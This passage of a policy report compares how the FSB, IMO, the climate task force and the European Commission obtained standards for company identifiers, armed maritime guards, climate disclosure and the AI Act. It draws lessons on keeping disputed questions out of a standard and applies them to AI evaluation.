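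Several organisations already had a code to sell. WatersTechnology's *Identifying a Winner* describes four competing codes, including a scheme from the barcode body GS1 and the bank code of Swift, the cooperative that carries messages between banks. According to A-Team Insight's *Swift's Janssens on its Bid to be the OFR Supported Legal Entity*, an ISO working group compared the candidates with the office's requirements, found that none met them and decided on a new code. Swift then dropped its own code and bid to issue the new one.

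The timeline in U.S. Treasury's *Legal Entity Identifier (LEI)* (2011) shows that ISO had a dedicated working group, a draft and a chosen issuer by March 2011, and that its first vote closed in June. A Swift manager told A-Team Insight that the work had become a priority within a traditionally slow process. ISO still missed the July deadline. In August the Office of Financial Research (2011) acknowledged significant progress but wanted more work. A month later the chair of ISO's financial services committee told international regulators that the committee had developed the standard to meet needs that regulators and industry had raised (ISO TC68, 2011).

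In November, the G20 leaders asked the FSB to prepare recommendations on a "governance framework" for the identifier by their next summit, but they did not ask anyone to write a code.

### What the FSB changed

ISO's national members supported the draft unanimously, the Global Financial Markets Association announced on behalf of the trade bodies that had lobbied for it. But the members also sent comments, and ISO missed its January 2012 target because it needed time to deal with them, according to WatersTechnology's *Ballot Result Means LEI Standard Won't Be Published in January*.

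By then the FSB was working on its answer to the G20. ISO had chosen Swift as registration authority, the single organisation that would issue the codes, and in spring 2012 the FSB asked ISO to remove that role from the standard. Finextra's *Swift faces lock out from LEI roll out* attributes the request to industry fears of a monopoly, while Global Custodian's *FSB Recommends Combined Command for LEIs* says the aim was to avoid a conflict between two systems of governance. Both explanations may be right. Regulators who were about to force firms to obtain a code had good reason to stop a standards body from choosing the only supplier.

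ISO agreed and sent the revised text to its members in a ballot that closed on 27 May, according to FTF News. It published ISO 17442 on 30 May. The FSB endorsed its own recommendations the same day, according to the Office of Financial Research's *Milestone Reached for the Global Initiative to Establish a Legal Entity Identifier* (2012). The FSB had also invited the leaders of ISO's committee onto its industry advisory panel, according to Mondo Visione's *ISO Standard Provides Global Solution For Legal Entity Identification For Financial Services* (2012). The two sides could settle such matters there.

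The FSB's request led ISO to change a text that its members had already approved unanimously, and the change took only weeks. ISO could have refused, but a code that regulators rejected would have had few users.

The FSB's report in June contained 35 recommendations, which the G20 endorsed at Los Cabos. Under these, a Regulatory Oversight Committee of public authorities is in charge of the system, a non-profit foundation runs it, and local organisations issue the codes. When the system needs new standards, the committee should "strongly consider" existing standards bodies, provided they incorporate its requirements. The committee therefore can't dictate what ISO writes, but it can decline to use ISO's standards.

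The first standard did not cover which companies owned which. Regulators wanted this information so that they could add up the risks of a whole group, but confidentiality laws in some countries restricted sharing it. The FSB asked for proposals by the end of 2012, but the system began collecting ownership data only in May 2017, nearly five years after the FSB's report. By comparison, ISO had taken about 14 months to turn its draft of the code into a published standard.

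### Three million codes

Publishing the standard did not persuade many firms to register. In spring 2012 Virginie O'Shea, an analyst at Aite Group, told FTF News that investment firms hardly knew what the identifier was and had made no preparations. She thought fines would get their attention. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives, required identifiers in swap reports from 16 July, less than seven weeks after publication.

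Just over 3.1 million identifiers were active at the end of June 2026, according to the latest figures in GLEIF's *Global LEI System Business Report* (2026). GLEIF attributes recent growth in India, Latvia and Lithuania mainly to regulation.

But only 62% of those identifiers are in good standing, which requires the holder to confirm its details every year. Almost 1.2 million are overdue for confirmation. In Japan 90% of holders renew, compared with only 2% in China. Many firms seem to obtain a code because a rule requires one and then neglect it when nobody checks. Firms could neglect a safety standard in the same way if a regulator asked to see a certificate only once.

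### Guns on merchant ships

IMO's members had argued for years about weapons on merchant ships. In 1993 its Maritime Safety Committee strongly discouraged carrying them. Shipowners hired armed guards anyway as piracy increased off Somalia. By May 2011 the committee neither endorsed nor condemned the practice, according to IMO's *Private Armed Security*. It left the choice to individual ships, subject to the law of the flag state (the country where the ship is registered).

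The companies supplying the guards had no agreed minimum standard to meet. Contractors' killing and injuring of civilians in Iraq and Afghanistan had prompted codes for private security on land, but Siebels (2014), in *New ISO Standard for Private Maritime Security Companies*, considered these codes unsuited to the sea.

In May 2012 the Maritime Safety Committee spent a day and a half on what Marine Link's *Guidance for Private Maritime Security Providers Agreed by IMO's MSC* (2012) called an "intense debate". It agreed interim guidance for private maritime security companies, including rules on the use of force. It also rejected self-regulation by the industry, concluded that ISO was best placed to write a standard, and sent ISO all its relevant guidance to base it on. InterManager, which represents ship managers, passed on a Lloyd's List report that IMO meant this guidance as a minimum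 requirement.

IMO had reason to prefer that another body write the standard, because its members could not agree on whether ships should carry armed guards and an IMO standard might have looked like approval. A security industry white paper on the shipping site gCaptain lists IMO's decision "not to take the lead" among the driving factors in what followed.

ISO's committee for ships, TC 8, drafted the text with IMO's participation. The committee could build on ISO 28000, a 2007 standard for managing security in supply chains, which auditors already used to certify companies. The new document, ISO/PAS 28007, explains how a company that supplies armed guards should apply ISO 28000. It adds a model contract and guidance on training, casualties, incident reports and investigations. The committee's chair, Charlie Piersall, a retired US Navy captain, boasted of "record time" in ANSI's *New ISO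 Standard Sets Guideline for Armed Maritime Guards* (2013). The cover of ISO's *Ships and marine technology* (2012) is dated 15 December, although IMO gives November. Either way, the work took less than seven months.

Shipping associations worried that the standard might "institutionalise the armed deterrent", according to an opinion article in The Maritime Executive, *Higher Standards of Private Security* (2012). The standard could not settle that dispute, and TC 8 did not need it to, because IMO had already left the decision on carrying guns to the flag states.

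### What a Publicly Available Specification gives up

A PAS, or Publicly Available Specification, is a document for urgent needs that a committee can publish by simple majority, without an enquiry. The committee saves at least 12 weeks and doesn't have to seek broader agreement first. But it can publish over the objections of 14 members out of 30, and national bodies outside the committee lose their vote. For armed guards, these might include the national bodies of coastal states that worry about foreign weapons in their ports but have little interest in the committee's other work on ships.

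The six-year limit on the life of a PAS gives opponents a second chance. ISO replaced the PAS on guards with a full standard, ISO 28007-1, after 27 months. The British standards body's catalogue dates the full standard, ISO's *Ships and marine technology* (2015), to 26 March 2015.

Still, companies may already rely on a PAS by the time of the second vote. By 2015 security companies had paid for audits against the PAS, and shipowners had begun to look for certificates. A national body that wanted a different approach would have had to persuade others to make those firms start again. Opponents of a PAS therefore cannot count on the later vote to undo it.

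ISO 17442 went through the full procedure and took only about 14 months from draft to publication. If every national body agrees, the full procedure can be fairly quick, and a coordinating body gains less from the PAS route than the comparison of voting rules suggests.

### Why shipowners asked for certificates

Neither ISO nor IMO could require security companies to follow the guidelines, and the pressure to do so came largely from customers. Chattin (2014), in *Standard Risk*, credits commercial shipping with driving demand for the new benchmarks, though he ran a certification firm and had an interest in saying so. The shipowners' association BIMCO let certified companies apply for associate membership, according to Seatrade Maritime. Security companies that wanted to work for large shipowners therefore had a commercial reason to pay for an audit.

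ISO called the document's recommendations guidelines, but a company had to follow all of them to claim compliance. However, ISO allowed first-party compliance, in which a company assesses itself, even though IMO had turned to ISO partly because IMO did not support self-certification. The customers who insisted on an outside audit did more than the document to meet IMO's wish to avoid self-certification.

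| | Company identifier | Armed guards |
|---|---|---|
| First request | US Office of Financial Research, November 2010 | IMO, May 2012 |
| Deadline | July 2011, which ISO missed | none in IMO's account |
| Who wrote the text | ISO's financial services committee | ISO's ships committee, from IMO guidance |
| What ISO stood to gain | a place in regulators' reporting rules | IMO's backing and new users for ISO 28000 |
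| Main dispute | which code, and who would issue it | whether ships should carry armed guards |
| Time from request to publication | 18 months | under seven months for the PAS, 34 for the full standard |
| Main reason firms used it | regulation | demand from shipowners |

### Demand, narrow questions and speed

The evidence supports only part of the explanation that ISO moved quickly because industry already wanted the standards and the technical questions were narrow.

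Industry had wanted a common company code for years without getting one. In 2010, for the first time, a public authority published its criteria and promised to make a successful code compulsory. Demand for a standard mattered more directly in the case of armed guards, because shipowners were already hiring them and needed a way to tell good companies from bad ones. But shipowners' associations were among those with doubts about the draft.

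ISO took less time to finish the standard for managing companies that send armed guards to sea than the one for a 20-character company identifier, even though the armed-guard standard had a much broader subject, involving training, weapons, injuries and the law of several countries. It was faster because ISO had IMO's text, an existing management standard and a lighter procedure.

In both cases, the most disputed question stayed out of the standard. The FSB took over the choice of who would issue the codes and left ownership data for later. IMO left the decision about guns to flag states. The loan-loss project could not do the same, because the accounting boards disagreed about the calculation that the standard had to contain. Two quick successes cannot show how often such requests fail, but whether the dispute could be kept out of the standard fits all three outcomes better than industry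 demand does.

### A request about AI evaluation

For AI evaluation, a coordinating body could copy this approach by first asking for the parts of a standard that all evaluators could use, whatever their methods. A standard might require every report to identify the exact version of the model, the tools it could use, the number of attempts and the scoring method. If two laboratories test different versions of a model under the same name, a regulator comparing their results could mistake them for results on the same version. The company code solved a similar problem with identifying firms.

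A second possible standard would be modelled on the one for guards and cover how an evaluation organisation trains its staff, keeps records and handles incidents. ISO could probably write that fairly quickly too. But an audit of an evaluator's management would not establish that its tests can find a dangerous capability, though buyers and ministers might assume that it did. An audit of a security company's management likewise doesn't establish that its guards will act well under attack.

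The dispute over method is harder to set aside, because most of the safety value comes from the method. The group working on the company code could compare its candidates with a published list and see by inspection whether a code contained a firm's address. But finding out whether a test of an AI model predicts what the model will do in use requires experiments, preferably ones in which several laboratories apply rival methods to the same models. A coordinating body that wants a standard method should publish its criteria and pay for those comparisons before it asks for a vote.

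It could instead ask for a PAS and let a bare majority choose a method. A PAS has a limited life, which would suit a field where tests go out of date quickly. But if 14 of 30 countries had voted against the method, their regulators would have little reason to require it, and developers could end up running one test for the countries that supported it and another for the rest.

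## From a task force to a standard: climate disclosure

When the FSB took up climate change in 2015, no standards body with official international backing covered what companies should tell investors about it. The FSB therefore had a group of companies and investors write recommendations. Firms used these for several years before a new standards body turned them into a standard, IFRS S2, which kept most of their content. Governments have been slower to require it, and several weakened their plans to do so in 2026.

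### The task force

In April 2015 the G20 asked the FSB to review, with the private sector, how finance could take account of climate-related issues, but did not ask for a standard. The FSB concluded that lenders, insurers and investors needed better information from companies. In November it proposed an industry-led task force, modelled on an earlier one for disclosure by banks (FSB, 2015). The FSB's Charter would have let it fill this gap itself, but it left the drafting to industry.

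At the Paris climate conference on 4 December, FSB chair Mark Carney announced the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD), led by Michael Bloomberg (FSB, 2015). According to FSB (2016), the task force balanced "preparers", the companies that publish reports, with "users", who rely on the reports when they lend, insure or invest.

The task force put a draft out for public consultation in December 2016 and published its final recommendations in June 2017, 18 months after Carney's announcement. They have four themes and eleven disclosures:

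- governance: the board's oversight of climate risks, and management's role
- strategy: the risks and opportunities, their effect on the business, and how the strategy would hold up in different climate scenarios
- risk management: how the company identifies climate risks, how it manages them, and how both fit into its wider risk management
- metrics and targets: the measures the company uses, its greenhouse gas emissions, and its targets

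### Supporters and full reporters

By the time of the task force's last report, more than 4,800 organisations, including regulators and governments, had pledged support (Morrison, *Climate Disclosure (TCFD) Update*, 2023). Among the world's 100 largest companies, 97 had declared support, reported in line with the recommendations, or both (Regulation Tomorrow, *TCFD 2023 status report*, 2023). But a company could declare support without disclosing anything. The task force also read the reports of 1,365 companies and found far fewer that followed all its recommendations.

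| Disclosures made for fiscal year 2022 | Share of companies | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 90% | 1,230 |
| At least five | 58% | 790 |
| All eleven | 4% | 55 |

Reporting improved quickly. Only 18% of companies had made at least five disclosures for 2020, according to the FSB's *2023 TCFD Status Report*, but the average rose from 3.2 disclosures that year to 5.3 two years later (Changemakr Asia's *TCFD*). The improvement was not entirely voluntary, because some governments had begun to put pressure on companies. From 2021 the UK's listing rules required companies to follow the recommendations or explain why they had not, an approach called "comply or explain" (HSF Kramer's *FCA consultation on the implementation of UK SRS reporting*).

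Even when companies disclose climate risk, they may give little detail. The research firm MSCI evaluated more than 25,000 companies between 2023 and 2025 and found that 81% mentioned physical climate risk, such as floods or heat, in their annual reporting. Only 27% gave details, according to The Business Times' *Only 22% of Singapore-listed companies make physical climate risk disclosures in detail*. A coordinating body that promotes a method for AI evaluation should therefore count the developers that publish complete results and give little weight to the number that sign a pledge.

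### From recommendations to IFRS S2

The IFRS Foundation, which oversees the International Accounting Standards Board, created the International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB) in November 2021. The ISSB absorbed several organisations in 2022, including the Climate Disclosure Standards Board and the Sustainability Accounting Standards Board, according to Accounting Today's *IOSCO endorses ISSB standards*.

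The board had published a draft climate standard by March 2022. The foundation's staff compared that draft with the task force's text and found it consistent with all four themes and all eleven disclosures (IFRS Foundation's *Comparison [Draft] IFRS S2 Climate-related Disclosures with the TCFD Recommendations*, 2022). The board had already settled the outline, so it could use the consultation to work on detail. It published IFRS S2 on 26 June 2023, together with IFRS S1, which covers sustainability reporting in general.

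The IFRS Foundation's *Comparison IFRS S2 Climate-related Disclosures with the TCFD recommendations* (2023) shows how the standard treats each of the task force's eleven recommended disclosures. The standard keeps all eleven, usually with more detail, but in two places it requires less than the task force recommended.

| Theme | Kept | Added or made stricter | Made looser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | both disclosures | how mandates and role descriptions cover climate | |
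| Strategy | all three | where in the value chain the risks lie; any plan for moving to a low-carbon business | companies choose their own scenarios |
| Risk management | all three | data sources and assumptions; changes since last year; how the company finds opportunities | |
| Metrics and targets | all three | measures for each industry; use of carbon credits; whether a third party has validated the target | emissions only if material |

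The changes are clearest in the rules on emissions. Scope 1 emissions come from a company's own operations, Scope 2 from producing the energy it buys, and Scope 3 from the rest of its value chain, including its suppliers and customers. The task force asked for Scope 3 figures "if appropriate", which gave companies considerable discretion. IFRS S2 requires them whenever they are material, meaning they could influence investors' decisions. A bank must also disclose information about the emissions of the businesses it lends to, known as financed emissions, which usually matter far more than those from its own offices.

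The board was more lenient than the task force on Scope 1 and 2 emissions. In 2021 the task force had updated its guidance to encourage every company to disclose these emissions, whether or not they were material. Under the ISSB's standards, a company can leave out immaterial figures. The task force had also asked companies to test their strategy against a scenario with warming of 2°C or less. IFRS S2 does not specify a scenario, but a company must say whether it used one aligned with the latest international climate agreement.

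A voluntary text can be more demanding because companies can ignore the parts they dislike. In the task force's review, 96% of companies left out at least one disclosure. A company that claims to comply with the ISSB's standards has to meet all the requirements that apply to it. For most companies, having to meet them all is a bigger change than any single requirement the ISSB added.

The board has since relaxed the standard slightly. In December 2025 it published amendments to make the rules on measuring and disclosing emissions simpler and more flexible, according to Global ELR's *FCA consults on UK SRS aligned disclosure rules for UK listings* (2026).

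### Why the new board took the text

Thousands of companies had already organised their reporting around the recommendations, and some regulators had written them into rules. If the board had started again, those companies would have had to collect different information for no obvious benefit. Companies that apply IFRS S2 automatically meet the task force's recommendations (IFRS Foundation, 2023), so they do not need to follow both texts.

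Investors also had a practical reason to want the same disclosures from every company. In a 2022 survey by the task force, asset managers and asset owners said the main difficulty in their own climate reporting was insufficient information from the companies they invest in.

The task force's text also suited the ISSB because it already served investors, the audience the ISSB writes for. Existing use alone cannot explain why the ISSB built on that text, because companies also widely used other frameworks, such as the Global Reporting Initiative (GRI) standards, which cover a company's effects on the economy, the environment and people.

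The ISSB was also new in 2021. The two accounting boards had struggled to agree on loan losses partly because each had established users and a position to defend. The ISSB had neither, and it needed a first standard quickly to show that it was worth having, so a respected draft was more useful to it than it would have been to an older body. The American standards institute NIST uses a similar method for AI when it writes "zero drafts" outside a standards body and then submits them.

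The ISSB also stood to gain the backing of the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), whose members regulate the world's securities markets. IOSCO had encouraged the IFRS Foundation to create the board, as the foundation's chair acknowledged in its *ISSB Standards endorsed by IOSCO* (2023). IOSCO published its criteria for endorsing the future standards in June 2021, before the board existed. The US Treasury's research office had similarly listed the features it wanted in the company identifier.

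IOSCO (2023) announced its endorsement on 25 July, a month after the standards came out. IOSCO's chair, Jean-Paul Servais, said that the G20, the G7 and the FSB relied on IOSCO to judge whether the standards were fit for purpose (Accountancy Age's *IOSCO chair*, 2023). But IOSCO asks its members only to consider how they "might adopt, apply or otherwise be informed by" the standards. It encourages either compulsory or voluntary use, so a regulator could follow the advice while doing almost nothing.

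The FSB then closed its task force. In July 2023 it asked the IFRS Foundation to take over monitoring companies' climate disclosures, according to DRSC (2023), the German accounting standards body. In October FSB (2023) confirmed that the ISSB would do this from 2024 and published the task force's last report. The handover made it clear which text companies should follow. But the organisation that wrote the standard now also monitors progress, and it has an interest in describing that progress generously.

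The ISSB issued IFRS S2 eight years and two months after the G20's request, longer than either accounting board took to issue its standard on loan losses. The ISSB's own work took less than 20 months. Most of the rest went on the task force's drafting and on years of voluntary use, when companies and regulators could find out whether the recommendations worked.

### Should industry write the first draft?

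Companies that would have to make the disclosures helped decide what they should be. These companies had an interest in requirements that were cheap to meet and unlikely to embarrass them. Five of the eleven disclosures, those on governance and risk management, cover only who is responsible for climate risk and what procedures the company follows. A company could in principle publish no emissions figures and still be among the 58% that made at least five disclosures.

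Some of the early support came from the drafters' own employers. When the consultation opened in 2016, the firms that had supplied members issued statements welcoming the draft. FSB (2016) noted that these firms had a combined market value of $1.5 trillion and were responsible for almost $20 trillion of assets. Their support was useful evidence that large firms would use the text, but it did not show that the text was demanding enough.

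In the task force's defence, its members were chosen partly to include people who wanted more disclosure, such as investors and insurers, who lose money when a company hides a risk. The public could comment on the draft, and the ISSB later held its own consultation and made many of the requirements stricter. IOSCO then carried out an independent review. The ISSB loosened the text on scenarios and on Scope 1 and 2 emissions, so on those points the industry group had been stricter.

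This is a good answer to the charge that industry kept the requirements weak, but it is less convincing on what the text left out. The task force wrote for investors, so it asked how climate change might affect a company, and the later stages kept that focus. The European Union's standards use "double materiality", which also covers the company's effects on people and the environment. If a factory's pollution harms its neighbours but is unlikely to affect the company's profits, the EU standards can require disclosure where the ISSB's do not.

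The same omission would matter more in AI. A task force of AI developers and their business customers might write a sensible text on evaluation, since customers want to know whether a product works. But the victim of a cyberattack carried out with an AI model may be neither a developer nor a customer. Whoever sets up such a task force should include harm to outsiders in its terms of reference, because a standards body that inherits the draft may improve what it already covers without adding new topics.

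### Where the standard applies in late 2026

By 22 July 2026, 35 jurisdictions had adopted the ISSB's standards and 11 more planned to, according to S&P Global's *Where does the world stand on ISSB adoption?* (2026). That count includes jurisdictions where use is voluntary. A year earlier, the IFRS Foundation (2025) counted 36, but it included jurisdictions still finalising their plans.

Mandatory disclosure rules took effect in Chile, Qatar and Mexico at the start of 2026, S&P Global reported in February. Japan has finalised its own, according to S&P Global's *European Commission proposes EU Taxonomy revisions, California sets deadline for emissions reporting* (2026). Thailand will first require companies in its index of 50 large stocks to report data for 2027 (Governance & Accountability Institute's *Making the Standards Work Together*, 2026).

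In July South Korea's government expanded the group of listed companies that must start reporting in 2028, lowering the threshold from 30 trillion won of assets to 10 trillion. It cited the effect of conflict in the Middle East on energy prices, a reason that has little to do with the G20's 2015 request.

Other governments have retreated or delayed:

- Brazil made reporting mandatory from January 2026, but in June its securities regulator switched to comply or explain, before any company had to publish a mandatory report.
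- The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) proposed to make the climate standard mandatory for listed companies, then chose comply or explain in its final rules of 30 September (National Law Review's *UK Replaces TCFD Climate Disclosure Rules with Broader Sustainability Reporting*, 2026).
- Nigeria moved its mandatory start from 2027 to 2028. Oyerinde and Olatubosun (2026), in *Fourteen Months to Go*, consider one year's delay tolerable but warn that it could invite another.
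- China has issued a climate standard based on IFRS S2 without a timetable for requiring it.

The FCA's *PS26/19* (2026) replaces rules that already worked by comply or explain, so the British decision is less of a retreat than it looks. From 2027, listed companies will have a more detailed text with the same legal force. But the FCA declined to make the climate standard compulsory, even though it had a ready standard, IOSCO's endorsement and six years of experience with the recommendations.

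The European Union and the United States do not require IFRS S2. In March 2026 the EU greatly reduced the number of companies that must report under its own standards. The American SEC adopted separate climate rules in 2024, but lawsuits kept them from taking effect, and in May 2026 it proposed to rescind them. At the end of August it was still reviewing more than 19,000 comments, according to Mondaq's *Rescinded, Required, Pending* (2026). In 2023 the FSB reported that all its member jurisdictions had climate disclosure requirements, guidance or expectations, or had taken steps towards them (FSB, 2023). That description included proposals, which a new government can easily drop.

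California has its own law requiring large companies to report emissions. On 9 November 2026, a day before the first reports were due, a federal appeals court let the Scope 1 and 2 requirement take effect, while the Scope 3 requirement stayed on hold. The judges noted that about 82% of the companies in the S&P 500 share index already reported Scope 1 and 2 emissions, according to the Governance & Accountability Institute's *What Still Counts* (2026).

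## The European Commission's request for AI Act standards

The European Commission has more power over the standards bodies it addresses than the G20 or IMO had over theirs. It proposes EU laws and enforces some of them, helps fund the standards bodies, and can give a finished standard legal effect. But it cannot make the bodies accept a request or approve a text.

In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on ten subjects by 30 April 2025 to support the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence. By mid-October 2026 only one of the ten subjects had a standard with legal effect, and EU legislators had postponed the duties that the standards were meant to support.

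### From request to legal effect

Since 1985, many EU product laws have set only essential requirements and left the technical detail to European standards. Regulation 1025/2012 sets out how the Commission obtains those standards and recognises only three organisations that can write them: CEN, CENELEC and the telecommunications body ETSI.

The Commission first drafts a request that sets out what the standards must cover and when they are due. It discusses the draft with the standards bodies, member states, and groups representing consumers, workers and small firms. Hennessy and Mügge's 2026 study *European standardization in flux*, based on documents and ten interviews, found that much of the bargaining happens at this stage. The standards bodies then have a month to accept or refuse. Neither side wants a public refusal, so the Commission has good reason to settle objections first.

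After accepting a request, the standards bodies send the Commission a work programme and tell it about any changes. They must also report to it every year. For AI, they report every six months and must describe how they have involved small firms and groups that represent society, according to the Commission's reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Commission writes reporting duties into the request, whereas the FSB gets its reports from bodies that joined it voluntarily.

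Commission officials can also sit in on the drafting, but they cannot vote. The European Commission said in its reply that seven of them did so in JTC 21, the joint CEN and CENELEC committee for AI, set up in June 2021. Five came from the AI Office unit that supervises the Act's implementation. The officials explain the law to the experts and point out problems early, but do not write the text.

Once the standards body has approved a standard, the Commission assesses whether it meets the request and the law. If it does, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, which makes it a harmonised standard. Authorities then presume that a company following the standard meets the legal requirements it covers, which is called a presumption of conformity. Companies can comply in other ways, but must then show how they meet the requirements. Member states and the European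 Parliament can still object to a standard after publication, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the reference.

The Commission can therefore deny a standard legal effect but cannot rewrite it. Hennessy and Mügge place this relationship between delegation and orchestration. Like a principal, the EU granted CEN and CENELEC their exclusive role in writing harmonised standards and could take it back. But both are private organisations with long histories and largely independent income, so the EU would struggle to replace them. With ISO and IEC, the EU is closer to a pure orchestrator, because it relies on authority they already have.

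Funding is a weaker means of influence than it appears. The EU and the four countries of the European Free Trade Association contribute to all three European bodies. Hennessy and Mügge report that these payments to ETSI fell from just over €3 million in 2021 to just under €1.5 million in 2023, without a public explanation. Such a cut might punish an uncooperative body, but it would not help a committee finish a late draft.

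### The ten subjects

The AI Act sets its heaviest duties for providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The request, known as M/593, covered ten subjects that these providers must address. The right-hand column shows which subjects had a harmonised standard by mid-October 2026.

| Subject | Article of the AI Act | Harmonised standard |
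|---|---|---|
| Risk management | 9 | none |
| Data governance and quality | 10 | none |
| Record-keeping | 12 | none |
| Transparency towards users | 13 | none |
| Human oversight | 14 | none |
| Accuracy | 15 | none |
| Robustness | 15 | none |
| Cybersecurity | 15 | none |
| Quality management | 17 | EN 18286 |
| Conformity assessment | 43 | none |

Accuracy and robustness are the topics closest to AI evaluation. A standard on them could specify how a provider should test a system and report the results. Conformity assessment covers who checks the system. The Act allows some providers to assess their own systems and requires others to use an outside body.

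CEN and CENELEC gained a great deal by accepting the request. A harmonised AI standard would have a ready market, because thousands of companies would need to show that they comply with the Act. If the two bodies had refused, the Commission might have written the rules itself or turned to ETSI. It had given ETSI only a secondary role in the AI request, after complaining that some multinationals had more votes there than the bodies representing whole stakeholder communities.

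The Commission replaced M/593 in 2025 with a request that matched the final text of the Act. The new request also concerns high-risk systems. The recitals in the Commission's version tie the presumption of conformity to Articles 9 to 15.

### Why the drafts were late

The experts started work before the law was final. The Commission issued its request, M/593, 14 months before the EU published the Act in July 2024. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *What will the role of standards be in AI governance?* (2023) noted at the time that nobody could determine how the standards would relate to the Act until legislators had finished it. The unfinished law explains only part of the delay, since six drafts were still far behind schedule in October 2025, 15 months after the Act was published.

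Several subjects also involve value judgements that a technical committee is badly placed to make. The Ada Lovelace Institute asked whether the "representativeness" of a dataset is a mathematical property, a legal issue or a moral question. Hennessy and Mügge ask how much bias may remain in a system. Suppose hiring software shortlists 30% of male applicants and 25% of equally qualified women. Engineers can agree on how to measure the gap, but an expert from a software company has no special claim to decide whether five percentage points is acceptable.

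ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard on how organisations should manage AI, was the obvious starting text, but it did not fit the Act. Standard-setters from JTC 21 told Hennessy and Mügge that it treats risk as operational risk, whereas the Act is concerned with risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. For example, if hiring software wrongly rejects disabled applicants, the applicants suffer, but the company that sells it may lose very little. The standard also covers an organisation and its processes, while the Act regulates products.

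More than 1,000 experts take part in JTC 21, more than in any other CEN-CENELEC technical committee. In November 2025 it had 40 AI standards published or in progress and had earmarked 31 of them to become harmonised standards. Wide participation brings in knowledge and makes the resulting standards easier to accept, but it also means more parties can object.

It's hard to say how much each of these causes mattered. Hennessy and Mügge interviewed people who would speak only off the record, and chose them largely by who was available. The interviews are good evidence of what insiders found difficult, but they can't show whether a smaller committee or a better starting text would have made it possible to meet the deadline.

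Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, offers a less charitable explanation: a few large companies dominate the work. Outsiders can't easily test this because CEN and CENELEC do not publish the experts' affiliations. In 2025 the campaign group asked the Commission for the affiliations and for one working group's agendas and minutes. Officials answered that they did not hold the affiliations or receive the agendas and minutes directly.

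The group then complained to the Ombudsman, citing a 2016 judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice treated harmonised standards as part of EU law, and arguing that people should be able to see who writes the law. In its reply, the European Commission accepted that it must monitor the work in detail, but called standardisation a private activity driven by the market and consensus. That answer is reasonable for an ordinary industrial standard but weaker for one that affects who gets a job interview. It also fits poorly with the Commission's account of how closely its own officials follow the committee.

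The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, sided at least partly with the complainants. In November 2026 she asked the Commission to make the development of the AI standards more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

### The shortcut of October 2025

In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC announced "exceptional measures" to speed up work on the standards. A small drafting group would finish the six most delayed drafts before the regular working groups saw them again. This suspended the usual process for those drafts, in which the whole working group develops the text through debate.

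Hennessy and Mügge call the measures unprecedented. National bodies in Europe and the United States expressed concern. A change to the European procedure also affects people who work on international standards, because ISO and CEN-CENELEC develop some standards in parallel.

CEN and CENELEC said they had consulted their institutional partners. It is unclear whether the Commission pushed them into the decision. Hennessy and Mügge argue that if it did, it went well beyond its remit. The Commission was already more involved than usual. It had decided to assess the AI standards with its own staff instead of the independent consultants who normally do this, and in February 2025 about a dozen officials had reviewed every draft.

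There is a good case for that involvement, because early comments save everybody time. When the Commission relied on outside consultants, a standards body often finished a text before learning that it would not qualify for legal effect. But a committee that depends on the Commission's approval may find it hard to treat the comments as only advice. One Commission policymaker told the researchers that winning an argument in standard-setting takes knowledge and good reasoning, and that nobody wins through political pressure. That may be true, although a Commission policymaker would have an interest in saying so.

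### The first standard to finish

The quality-management standard, EN 18286, was finished first. It covers how a provider organises its work so that its AI systems comply with the law, including who is responsible for what and which records to keep. JTC 21 wrote its own text, drawing on ISO/IEC 42001.

CEN's *prEN 18286* (2025) records that the draft went to national bodies for enquiry on 30 October 2025, six months after the original deadline for the finished standard. The final vote closed on 11 June 2026, according to CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), so the draft went through both ballots despite the hurry. CEN and CENELEC had published the standard by the end of July, when CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) called it the first in support of the Act.

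The Commission's decision to publish the reference took effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, about 41 months after the request. The Commission's assessment and the formalities took roughly the last three of those months. By comparison, ISO published its standard on company identifiers 18 months after the US Treasury's request.

Companies that follow EN 18286 are now presumed to comply with Article 17 of the Act, according to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026). The presumption covers only that article. A company that sells hiring software can use the standard to show that it has a proper quality-management system, but it must show by other means that the software is accurate and that its training data are suitable.

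It's unsurprising that this subject came first, because a management standard can require a company to set a limit for errors and check that it keeps to it, without specifying the limit. ISO's quickly produced standard on armed guards also dealt with management and left the most disputed question to others. The consumer organisation ANEC, whose experts worked on EN 18286 from the beginning, wanted clear requirements, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*. But the hardest questions about how an AI system should perform fall under the other nine subjects.

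### The law waits for the standards

The AI Act's high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to systems with a high-risk use, such as hiring, and a year later to AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices. A few months before the first date, companies had no harmonised standards to follow. The legislators responded with the Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

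| | Original date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems with a high-risk use | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

According to the second recital (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), the late standards made compliance more burdensome than the legislators had expected. So did member states' delays in setting up the authorities and assessment bodies that the Act needs. The late standards were therefore an important reason for the postponement, but not the only one.

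Legislators had legitimate reasons to wait for the standards. Without them, each company would have had to guess what "robust" means and perhaps redo the work a year later. Large companies can pay lawyers and consultants to make that guess, but small ones often can't.

But the delay will leave some systems outside the rules even after it ends. Systems already in service when the duties begin generally have to comply only if their design later changes significantly, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains. If a company puts new hiring software into service in November 2027, for example, the software can stay outside the rules for as long as its design doesn't change much, whereas under the original dates it would have had to comply from the start.

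The postponement also creates a bad incentive. Some of the companies that help write the standards will have to obey the law, and they have now seen that late standards can delay it. A company that finds the rules expensive therefore has less reason to compromise quickly than it would if the duties applied on a fixed date. Nothing suggests that anyone in JTC 21 stalled on purpose.

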